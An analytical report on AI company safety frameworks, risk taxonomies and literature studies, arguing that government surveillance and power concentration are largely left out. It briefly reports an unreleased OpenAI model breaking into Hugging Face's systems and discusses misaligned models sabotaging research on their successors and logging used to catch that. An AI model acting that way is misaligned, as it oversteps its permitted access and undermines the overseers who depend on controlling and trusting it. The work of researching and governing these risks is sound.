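The next AI summit, which Switzerland will host on 21 and 22 June 2027, may test whether governments are willing to discuss surveillance. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at a UN meeting in Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that Switzerland was chairing. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats that governments had to recognise. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports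 that the summit will focus on human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI, which could include surveillance but does not guarantee that it will be discussed. If Switzerland puts surveillance on the programme, other governments will have to say whether they mean their own surveillance or someone else's.

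## Company safety frameworks: which severe risks are tested for

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies for managing the most severe risks of their models. Such a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, sets out which risks the company tests its most capable models for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023.

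Company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so the risks a company chooses to list can affect what a regulator is able to enforce.

### From a named risk to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the process works for biological and chemical weapons:

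1. OpenAI names the risk and describes who might cause it. At the lower of its two limits, the adversaries are "non-state actors" who might commit terrorism, the same group that the British government singled out before the Bletchley summit and that ministers named in Seoul.
2. It sets limits on capability. A model reaches the "High" limit if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering work without human intervention.
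3. It tests the model. Automated tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what an attacker could get out of it. If the results are worrying, experts may follow up with laboratory studies.
4. It applies safeguards. The company can train the model to refuse, monitor users, restrict access to people it trusts, and protect the model from theft. A model at the High limit needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical limit needs them during development too.

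An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's top management can accept or reject.

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical limit for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for its release. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that limit, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the rewriting was still under way. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

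Companies can also weaken their promises about what they will do when a model reaches a limit. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations if other companies did not. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

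### The categories and where they came from

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's own safety body. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described a consensus emerging among AI companies around three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds a fourth risk, harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only that chapter.

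The table compares the code with five companies' frameworks. The Anthropic column uses version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI column combines the Preparedness Framework with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal requirements. The columns for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show their 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often. The traditions in the second column are a judgement based on who worked on each danger earlier.

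| Category | Main tradition | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025–26 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | xAI, 2025 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Arms control, existential-risk research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity | No separate limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Existential-risk research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No separate limit | No separate category |
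| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Existential-risk research | Yes | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes, exploratory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Content moderation | No | Legal document only | Yes | No | No separate limit | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Existential-risk research | Only as the "global balance of power" | No | No | No | No | As an example to consider |
| Surveillance by a government | Privacy, civil liberties | No | No | No | No | No | Only through privacy, as an example |

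None of the categories with their own limits came mainly from privacy research, and no company in the table would hold back a model because it was too useful for surveillance. Companies do have privacy policies, and Anthropic notes that its usage policy covers concerns outside its framework.

Companies have borrowed from each other openly. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its own criteria for choosing risks, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a long research plan on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks. It took its examples of severe misuse from risks that the AI safety community had already identified, citing an international scientific report and other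 companies' policies. NVIDIA's researchers had built their hazard list in the same way, so both lists may repeat earlier omissions.

Companies change their risk categories as they learn more. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter protection. In 2024 it decided that this had been a placeholder and that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify such protection. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 it added another for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, so it now counted governments among its adversaries, at least as makers of weapons.

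### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

In its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It also had ways to measure persuasion, and in 2024 it rated the text produced by its GPT-4o model a medium risk in that category.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where a video came from. It also said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, which limited the framework to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

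OpenAI gave up a limit that could stop it from releasing a model, but it still addressed political persuasion through content moderation. It kept its rules against using its products to manipulate political views, restricted their use for campaigning and lobbying, and continued to investigate influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the company's reasoning unconvincing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

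OpenAI's argument has some merit. Persuasion usually works through many messages over a long time, and its effect depends on who else is speaking and whether people trust the source. A laboratory test captures little of that, and monitoring real accounts may reveal more.

Defining severe harm by deaths or financial losses is harder to defend when the danger is political. If a ruling party used AI to win an election by fraud and nobody died, the damage might never appear in either measure. A company that defines severity this way will exclude most harm to political freedom without having to discuss it.

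In the same month, Shah and colleagues still listed persuasion among severe misuse risks because it could destabilise democracies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Within five months, two leading companies with access to much the same research had moved in opposite directions, so the science alone did not settle whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk.

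OpenAI then returned to harmful manipulation because of the law. On 28 May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complied with California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

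Legislation had put manipulation back on a list of risks, but OpenAI still set no capability tiers for it, so no level of persuasive ability would require the company to act. It set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI called its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeated that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

### Surveillance and dictatorship in DeepMind's plan

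Shah and colleagues sorted risks into four areas. In misuse, a user causes harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

They covered only misuse and misalignment. They left out structural risks, including the possibility that AI "enables unprecedented surveillance and stability of dictatorship lock-in". They cited Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for this possibility, so they drew the warning at least partly from existential-risk research. They called the structural problems serious, added that some might not count as severe harm, and left developing solutions to future work.

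Their reason was that such problems seldom have a single technical solution. Each needs its own approach, often including new norms or institutions, and deciding what counts as a solution may require a wider political discussion. An AI company is badly placed to decide that alone. This explanation is good evidence that they left the subject out deliberately. But they did not examine whether courts and elections already contain the danger, as someone who had judged it to be small would have done.

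Shah and colleagues described structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends. The category is a poor fit for a dictator who uses AI to stay in power, because the dictator intends that outcome. Rohin Shah, the first author, had raised a similar point about the word "structural" on LessWrong.

The dictator's surveillance might not count as misuse either. Shah and colleagues compared their definition of misuse to the one in the 2018 report on malicious use by Brundage and colleagues. The 2018 definition depends on whether someone meant to compromise other people's security, whereas the DeepMind definition depends on whether the user went against the developer's wishes. If a developer sells a police force a model for monitoring protests, police who use it for that are doing what the developer intended.

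Shah and colleagues also counted police, military and intelligence forces among the institutions that prevent severe harm, though they acknowledged gaps and shortcomings. They worried that AI could help criminals evade surveillance. They therefore treated surveillance as a protection when discussing misuse, but as a danger in the part they left for later.

### Why a capability test suits a weapons recipe

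In a human uplift trial, researchers test how much an AI model helps people do a task. Suppose they ask 100 volunteers without specialist training to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Half can use a new AI model, and the other half can use only the internet. If 5 of the 50 without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. The trial measures whether the model makes laboratory work easier to plan, since that difficulty is one obstacle for a would-be terrorist, but it cannot show whether anyone would build a real weapon.

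If researchers ran the same trial with police analysts, they would find that a model helps the analysts summarise posts about a protest, but it would help journalists just as much. The trial measures how well people can do the task, while the danger depends on who is doing it, how many people are in the file and what officers do with the file.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The table shows how these criteria apply to a weapons recipe and to the police file on protest organisers.

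| Criterion | Weapons recipe for a novice | Police file on protest organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a clear path to severe harm | Yes | A path to harm, but probably not to harm on this scale |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | Partly, through knowledge and laboratory skills | No, because tests score the summaries and not their effect on protesters |
| Severe: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | No |
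| Net new: impossible at this scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the novice needed the model | Perhaps, because officers could not have read so many posts |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not, because the harm builds up and someone could delete the file |

The safeguards also work poorly against surveillance. A company can train a model to refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus, and few honest users will notice, but a model that refused to summarise public posts would lose a basic function. Restricting access to trusted users would not help either, since a police force would normally pass the check.

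A framework can depend on usage as well as capability. Anthropic's policy refers to a "capability or usage threshold", and its limit for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive material the system can reach. A company could write a similar limit for surveillance, for example by requiring an outside review once a government customer uses a model to keep records on more than a certain number of people. The company would have to count people and inspect contracts, which is easier than measuring fear, but it would also have to look closely at what its customers do.

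### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning. Some criteria counted more than others towards the total.

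Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This is higher than Anthropic's score because different companies did best on different criteria.

The median score for identifying risks was 16 percent, and the combined best practice reached 47 percent. The score covered whether companies classify known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how a risk would lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for noticing threats outside them.

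That result helps explain how a danger can stay off the lists. If companies start with similar categories and hardly look beyond them, they can omit state surveillance without anyone deciding to. But a better score would not guarantee its inclusion, because a company could search widely for new weapons and new kinds of machine deception and still never consider its customers as a source of risk.

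Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management, and one of them was lead author of the paper that supplied their benchmark. They published their reasoning for every score, so others can check it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34 percent score applies to an earlier version.

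### Whether power concentration belongs in a framework

Companies usually use their newest models themselves before anyone else can, a practice called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes two dangers of this practice. A misaligned model might corrupt the research that produces its successors, or a company might gain enormous power without outsiders being able to detect or restrain it.

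The second danger is the best argument for including power concentration in frameworks. When a company releases a model, customers, rivals and regulators can see roughly what it does. If the company keeps the model for its own research, a few executives may be the only people who know how far ahead they are. They could use that lead to help someone seize power, as the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups warned, and lawmakers cannot easily respond to a lead they do not know about. Frameworks already require companies to test models, record the results and tell their boards, so they could reveal such a lead earlier.

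Some of the necessary controls also guard against misaligned AI. A company that logs its models' actions to catch sabotage can also use the logs to find an employee who is secretly training a model to obey him or her.

The argument for using the law instead is that a framework leaves the company to police itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and a separate trust also receive it. This is awkward when the danger might come from the chief executive. A company can also rewrite its framework whenever its board agrees, and the framework doesn't bind competitors as a law would. Many people would not want a private company deciding which elected governments are abusing their power.

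Unlike a capability limit, a contract can forbid a particular customer from using AI for a particular purpose. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was over this kind of restriction. But it works only if the company is prepared to lose the customer. The law also has a gap, since both European agreements on AI make exceptions for national security. Frameworks, laws and contracts would each cover cases that the others miss, so there is little reason to choose only one.

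None of the five companies in the table gives power concentration its own category. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closest. One of its limits applies to AI that could automate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For AI that reaches this limit, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that they restrict everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand.

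The rule about chief executives is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. The "global balance of power" also seems to refer mainly to relations between countries, so a government could use AI to watch its opponents at home for years without disturbing that balance.

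The EU code covers more risks on paper. Besides the four risks that every signatory must assess, it requires companies to look for others, such as threats to privacy and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. A company can conclude that its model poses none of these additional risks.

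## What counts of papers and risk lists show

Someone with a theory about AI safety can usually find a few frameworks, laws or hazard lists that fit it. Counting thousands of papers makes cherry-picking harder, although the person counting still chooses the papers and the categories.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI, machine learning or language processing. The other three were FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

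The search for relevant papers used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of each field. A language model then checked the papers that matched at least one keyword, and 6,442 papers remained.

The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed, while a paper with matches from only one list counted as pure. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

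Roytburg and Miller's main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind. Two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. In the study, 83.1 percent of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Chance alone would give roughly half if the two groups were of similar size.

This figure has two weaknesses. The first concerns the mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller reported homophily of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, which implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 links between them. Those 491 internal links are 83.1 percent of all 591, so the calculation has no third group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the figure excludes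 the people most likely to carry ideas between the two groups.

The second weakness is that when two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels. Suppose Ana and Ben write two papers on fairness together and nothing else. They will get identical labels because they collaborated, and their link will then count as evidence that people collaborate with others who share their label. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and the real one was much more divided. But shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, so this check cannot show how much of the division that effect causes. It would be better to judge each link by labelling both people using only the papers they wrote without each other.

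Roytburg and Miller also asked how many people connect the two communities. If Ana has written with Carla, and Carla has written with a safety researcher called Dev, then the shortest path from Ana to Dev runs through Carla. Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of such bridging connections, but the figure in their results table is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics.

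The connection between the two camps looks fragile mainly because of the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. The figure was 86.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels, so nearly all of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The two communities are somewhat further apart than chance would make them, though the shared-paper effect may explain part of that gap too.

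People in AI safety seem well connected to each other. Doctoral students in social science mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 prominent safety papers from 2015 to 2025, and found that over 95 percent belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than one in ten had several affiliations, but they made up over 60 percent of the quarter of authors who did most to connect others. Most of those with several affiliations had changed employers mid-career, often moving between universities and companies, so they could have carried ideas about who is dangerous with them.

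Readers objected that 200 papers was too few. The students also chose the papers by hand, partly from the field's own reading lists, and papers that insiders consider essential are likely to have well-connected authors. The map covers only AI safety, so it cannot show whether anyone brought in a threat model from security or privacy research.

### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers, using titles and abstracts. Their ethics collection is the 1,770 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings from 2018 to July 2025. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They left out safety papers about a single application, such as electricity grids, a rule that might have excluded a study of one police force's software if applied to the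 ethics collection.

Some terms appeared almost entirely in one collection. "Facial recognition", "injustice" and "recourse" (a way to challenge a decision) were typical of the ethics collection, while "catastrophic risks", "technical bugs" and "backdoors" (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) were typical of the safety collection. The concentration of "facial recognition" in the ethics collection supports the explanation that safety researchers left police surveillance to ethics researchers.

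However, the fields of AI safety and AI ethics have grown more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity between the two collections rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Safety researchers were therefore doing more than repeating what they had inherited. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent rise may come from researchers in both fields using AI to write, which makes their prose more uniform.

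One of the two also labelled all 3,550 papers by hand, choosing up to three risks for each. The ethics list had 60 risks and the safety list 56. The annotator saw both the papers and the labels in random order, which reduces some kinds of bias. But without a second annotator, we can't tell how often someone else would have chosen differently.

None of the labels in their appendix names a government as the source of harm. The table shows the closest ones, with a few others for comparison.

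| Label | Collection | Papers | Who causes the harm, according to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political destabilization and AI-assisted coups | Safety | 20 | Not stated |
| Design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Safety | 21 | Not stated |
| More effective and new kinds of cyberattack | Safety | 40 | Not stated |
| Mass data collection, including without consent | Ethics | 74 | Not stated |
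| Automated content moderation and censorship biases | Ethics | 35 | Not stated |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | Ethics | 22 | Employers, by implication |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | Ethics | 75 | Companies |
| Bias in automated decision-making | Ethics | 843 | Not stated |

The only label that mentions surveillance is about workers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh were evidently willing to name powerful organisations, since two of their labels refer to employers and companies. Many papers that criticise governments probably fall under broader labels. For example, a study of software that helps judges decide on bail would fit under "bias in automated decision-making", which describes what was wrong with the software but not who was using it.

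Most of the companies' frameworks set limits for weapons but not for coups, which is surprising given the counts of safety papers. Only 21 safety papers were about designing weapons and 20 about political destabilisation and coups, each about 1 percent of the collection. Companies therefore cannot have chosen weapons over coups simply because researchers had written much more about weapons.

Most safety papers don't describe anyone who intends harm. The most common label, "suboptimal modeling choices", applied to 282 papers. Such papers mention neither governments nor terrorists, so it would be odd to count them as evidence of trust in the state.

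Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the descriptions of their six broad ethics headings from Laura Weidinger and her colleagues at DeepMind, whose 2021 list had an entry for illegitimate surveillance and censorship under malicious uses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept that heading but gave it six labels of their own, ranging from deepfakes to immoral commands to robots, and none of them is about surveillance. This resembles what happened to the entries about governments when engineers wrote hazard lists for chatbots. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh developed their labels after exploring the papers, and they used the six malicious-use labels only 33 times in total, so there may have been few papers on malicious uses to label.

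The annotated dataset is public, so someone could reread the 74 papers on mass data collection and note who was collecting the data. That would take one person a few days and would show more about governments than either co-authorship network does.

### Broader than its image

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to test the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

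In November 2023 the researchers searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citations to eleven influential works, which brought the total to 2,783 candidates. They then selected the final set from these and sorted it by type of risk.

The largest of the eight types was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when part of its training data is mislabelled. Papers that directly discussed existential risk belonged to the smallest type, "undesirable behavior". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety has much in common with older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

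This is good evidence against tracing the whole field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An engineer doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to make a classifier work on blurred photographs. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, so it probably understates that side of the field.

The wider range of research still does not cover harm by governments. Only one of the eight types, adversarial attacks, is mainly about people who intend harm, and those people attack the AI system. Safety engineering may also contribute to this gap. Engineers who make aircraft or reactors safer can usually assume that the operator wants the machine to work properly. The police with the file on protest organisers also want their language model to work properly, so making it more reliable would not protect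 the organisers.

However, the search would have missed many papers about state misuse, because a researcher could write about police surveillance without using "safe", "robust" or "align". Even if the search had found such a paper, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would have excluded it unless its stated motivation included a need for safe AI algorithms. That rule suited their question, but it makes their results weak evidence of how much attention surveillance received.

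### Where risk lists put surveillance

Lists of risks are a more direct place to look for mentions of governments, because their writers set out to name dangers. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database maintained at MIT of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They sorted most of these risks into 24 categories, of which the average framework covered only eight.

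One category, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", covers both a government that watches its opponents and a marketing firm that floods a website with fake reviews of a candidate. We therefore can't tell from the category alone whether a framework placed in it mentions surveillance at all.

State misuse could also fall into several other categories. The table uses the longer descriptions and coverage figures from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), as updated in 2025, when the database held 65 frameworks.

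| Category | How the description refers to governments | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | Not in the short definition | 59% |
| Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | "Nefarious state actors" | 51% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | "Governments or other empowered actors" | 41% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Intelligence and military agencies as "legitimate" users | 25% |

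These descriptions depend partly on whether the government means well. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the whole group that includes surveillance as misuse by "bad actors". Someone sorting the risks might put the police file in that group, under privacy, or under power centralisation, depending on what they thought of the police. Slattery and colleagues put "legitimate" in quotation marks when they wrote about intelligence agencies, so they may have had doubts about the word.

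In the 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and they call these very different risks. But they do not give government surveillance its own category.

The database also suggests that people did not overlook political power. Power centralisation appeared in 41 percent of frameworks, compared with 48 percent for AI pursuing its own goals. Because the frameworks come from many fields besides AI safety, this does not show that safety researchers shared the concern, only that they could easily have come across it.

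The 74 frameworks are not independent, because people who write risk lists often start from earlier ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine additions, including the British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. If someone later adapts that paper's list, the same choices could be counted again. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single kind of risk or a single sector, which makes sense for a general database but rules out a report devoted to police cameras.

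The AI Risk Repository recorded whether each risk came from a human or an AI system. In August 2024, 34 percent came from humans and 51 percent from AI, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024). By the 2026 paper, the figures were 38 and 42 percent, so the newer frameworks had shifted the balance towards people. But "human" can mean a teenager, a terrorist or a government minister, and a further column for the type of person or organisation would make it possible to count governments separately.

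The merged category also affects counts of actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has listed 84 incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Even a separate count for surveillance would be hard to interpret, because a protest organiser may never learn about a police file, while fraud victims often discover that they have lost money.

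### What laws and policies cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* applies the same 24 categories to what governments write. Researchers used a language model to rate more than 1,000 laws, standards and other policy documents from an archive run by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five least-covered risks were power centralisation, AI welfare, interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work, and environmental damage. Security flaws, unreliable systems and privacy were among the most covered.

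Governments write a great deal about their own use of AI. In a pilot of the same project, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reported that public administration, scientific research and national security were the sectors with the most coverage. This counts against the reading that governments avoid writing rules about their own power.

These results are compatible because a document can cover a sector without restraining it. A plan to help the army buy AI faster and a ban on using AI to track dissidents are both about national security. The ratings might also leave out some rules that limit state power in practice. For example, a law requiring police to delete their files after ninety days would probably count as privacy.

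The MIT researchers suggest that lawmakers may cover risks that fit existing legal concepts, a less cynical explanation for the pattern than self-interest. Privacy has been a legal subject for decades, but most legal codes have no heading for "power centralisation". Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Most of the documents are American, many of them federal proposals, and the language model tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance vocabulary.

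### What a count leaves unexplained

None of these projects measured what AI safety inherited from earlier technology debates. A security engineer might read about mass surveillance for ten years without writing a paper with anyone who studies it, and a co-authorship network would show no connection. The network would also link two people who wrote a paper together but disagree about whom to trust.

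Counts of topics also can't show why a topic is missing. If a safety institute publishes nothing on surveillance by its own government, the count is zero whether its staff inherited the gap from earlier technology debates or the gap has another cause.

Rogaway's small comparison of who cited two cryptography papers came closer to measuring influence than the much larger count of privacy papers, which recorded what researchers studied but not where they had learned to study it. A good test would need to combine the two approaches.

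### A citation test for inheritance

Such a test would ask whether authors who borrow from an older work also take over its assumptions about who is dangerous and who can be trusted. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose documents that contain a threat model.** A random sample would be wasteful. If 1 percent of safety papers concern political misuse, 200 random papers would include about two. Researchers should instead collect papers, risk lists and company frameworks that describe deliberate harm, and choose them by publisher or venue so that keywords do not decide the result.
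2. **Record each threat model with the references hidden.** Two people would independently note the adversary, the victim, the means and the trusted party, and whether a democratic government could be the adversary. They would then report how often they agreed.
3. **Read the references in context.** Only borrowing counts as a possible route of inheritance, so researchers would set aside citations that merely give background or express disagreement.
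4. **Record the threat models of the older works in the same way.** This would show whether the gap existed before AI safety could have inherited it.
5. **Find a comparison for each borrowed work.** It should be a work from the same field and period, on a similar subject, that the authors did not cite.
6. **Calculate the difference.** If I stands for the apparent effect of borrowing, then

 I = P(same assumption | borrowed) − P(same assumption | not cited)

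If safety documents share an assumption about governments with 70 percent of the works they borrow from and 50 percent of the comparison works, the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap close to zero would mean that borrowing from a work doesn't predict sharing its assumptions. A positive gap could also arise because people like to cite those they already agree with. To separate borrowing from prior agreement, researchers could compare what the same author wrote before and after first using an older work. They could also look for odd details that two documents are unlikely to share by chance, as scholars of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. The phrase "High Risk Government Decision Making" in NVIDIA's hazard list, which closely matches OpenAI's earlier policy, is one such clue. To test rival explanations, researchers would record who paid for each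 document, whether its publisher had government customers, what its authors' legal remit was, and whether anyone had a usable test for the harm. If the gap disappears when they compare only documents with similar funding, money is probably the better explanation.

Some security documents, including the internet engineers' consensus of 2014, treat states as attackers, while others assume that states act in good faith. If safety authors who borrowed from the first kind left out governments just as often as those who borrowed from the second, the thesis would fail this test, because inherited assumptions would explain very little.

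Nobody appears to have run a test like this on AI safety. The doctoral students who mapped the 200 papers considered using citations but decided against it, partly because a citation can mean many things and partly because newer papers have had less time to collect them. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship for similar reasons. Reading each citation in context would address the first problem, but a coder who spent two minutes on each reference would need 300 hours to cover 300 documents with 30 references each.

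Company frameworks would be harder to study because they often cite few sources, so researchers would have to rely more on shared wording. People who learned a threat model from a colleague, or at a workshop held under the Chatham House Rule, may not have cited a source for it.

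## Democratic governments as the threat: deployed systems and the Anthropic dispute

Police forces and welfare offices in democracies already use AI in ways that fit no category on most risk lists. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government went to court after the company refused to allow two such uses of its models.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that police, soldiers and officials have used on the public. Four came from countries that democracy indexes rate as democracies, and two from autocracies. They focused on authoritarian practices, which can occur under any government, such as intimidating people before they have done anything and keeping safeguards that exist only on paper.

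They collected news investigations, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and official statements, mostly in July and August 2025. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to its current state, and noted any features that could support authoritarian practices. They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, such as links between large databases and safeguards that users ignored, although they had expected the features to differ significantly.

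| System | Country | Purpose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate readers | United States | Recording passing cars for police, businesses and residents | Police must log a reason for each search, but often write something vague |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion under a patchwork of recommendations |
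| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city dropped it |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Monitoring residents of Xinjiang | It combines medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs |
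| Sfera | Russia | Recognising faces on the Moscow metro | By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

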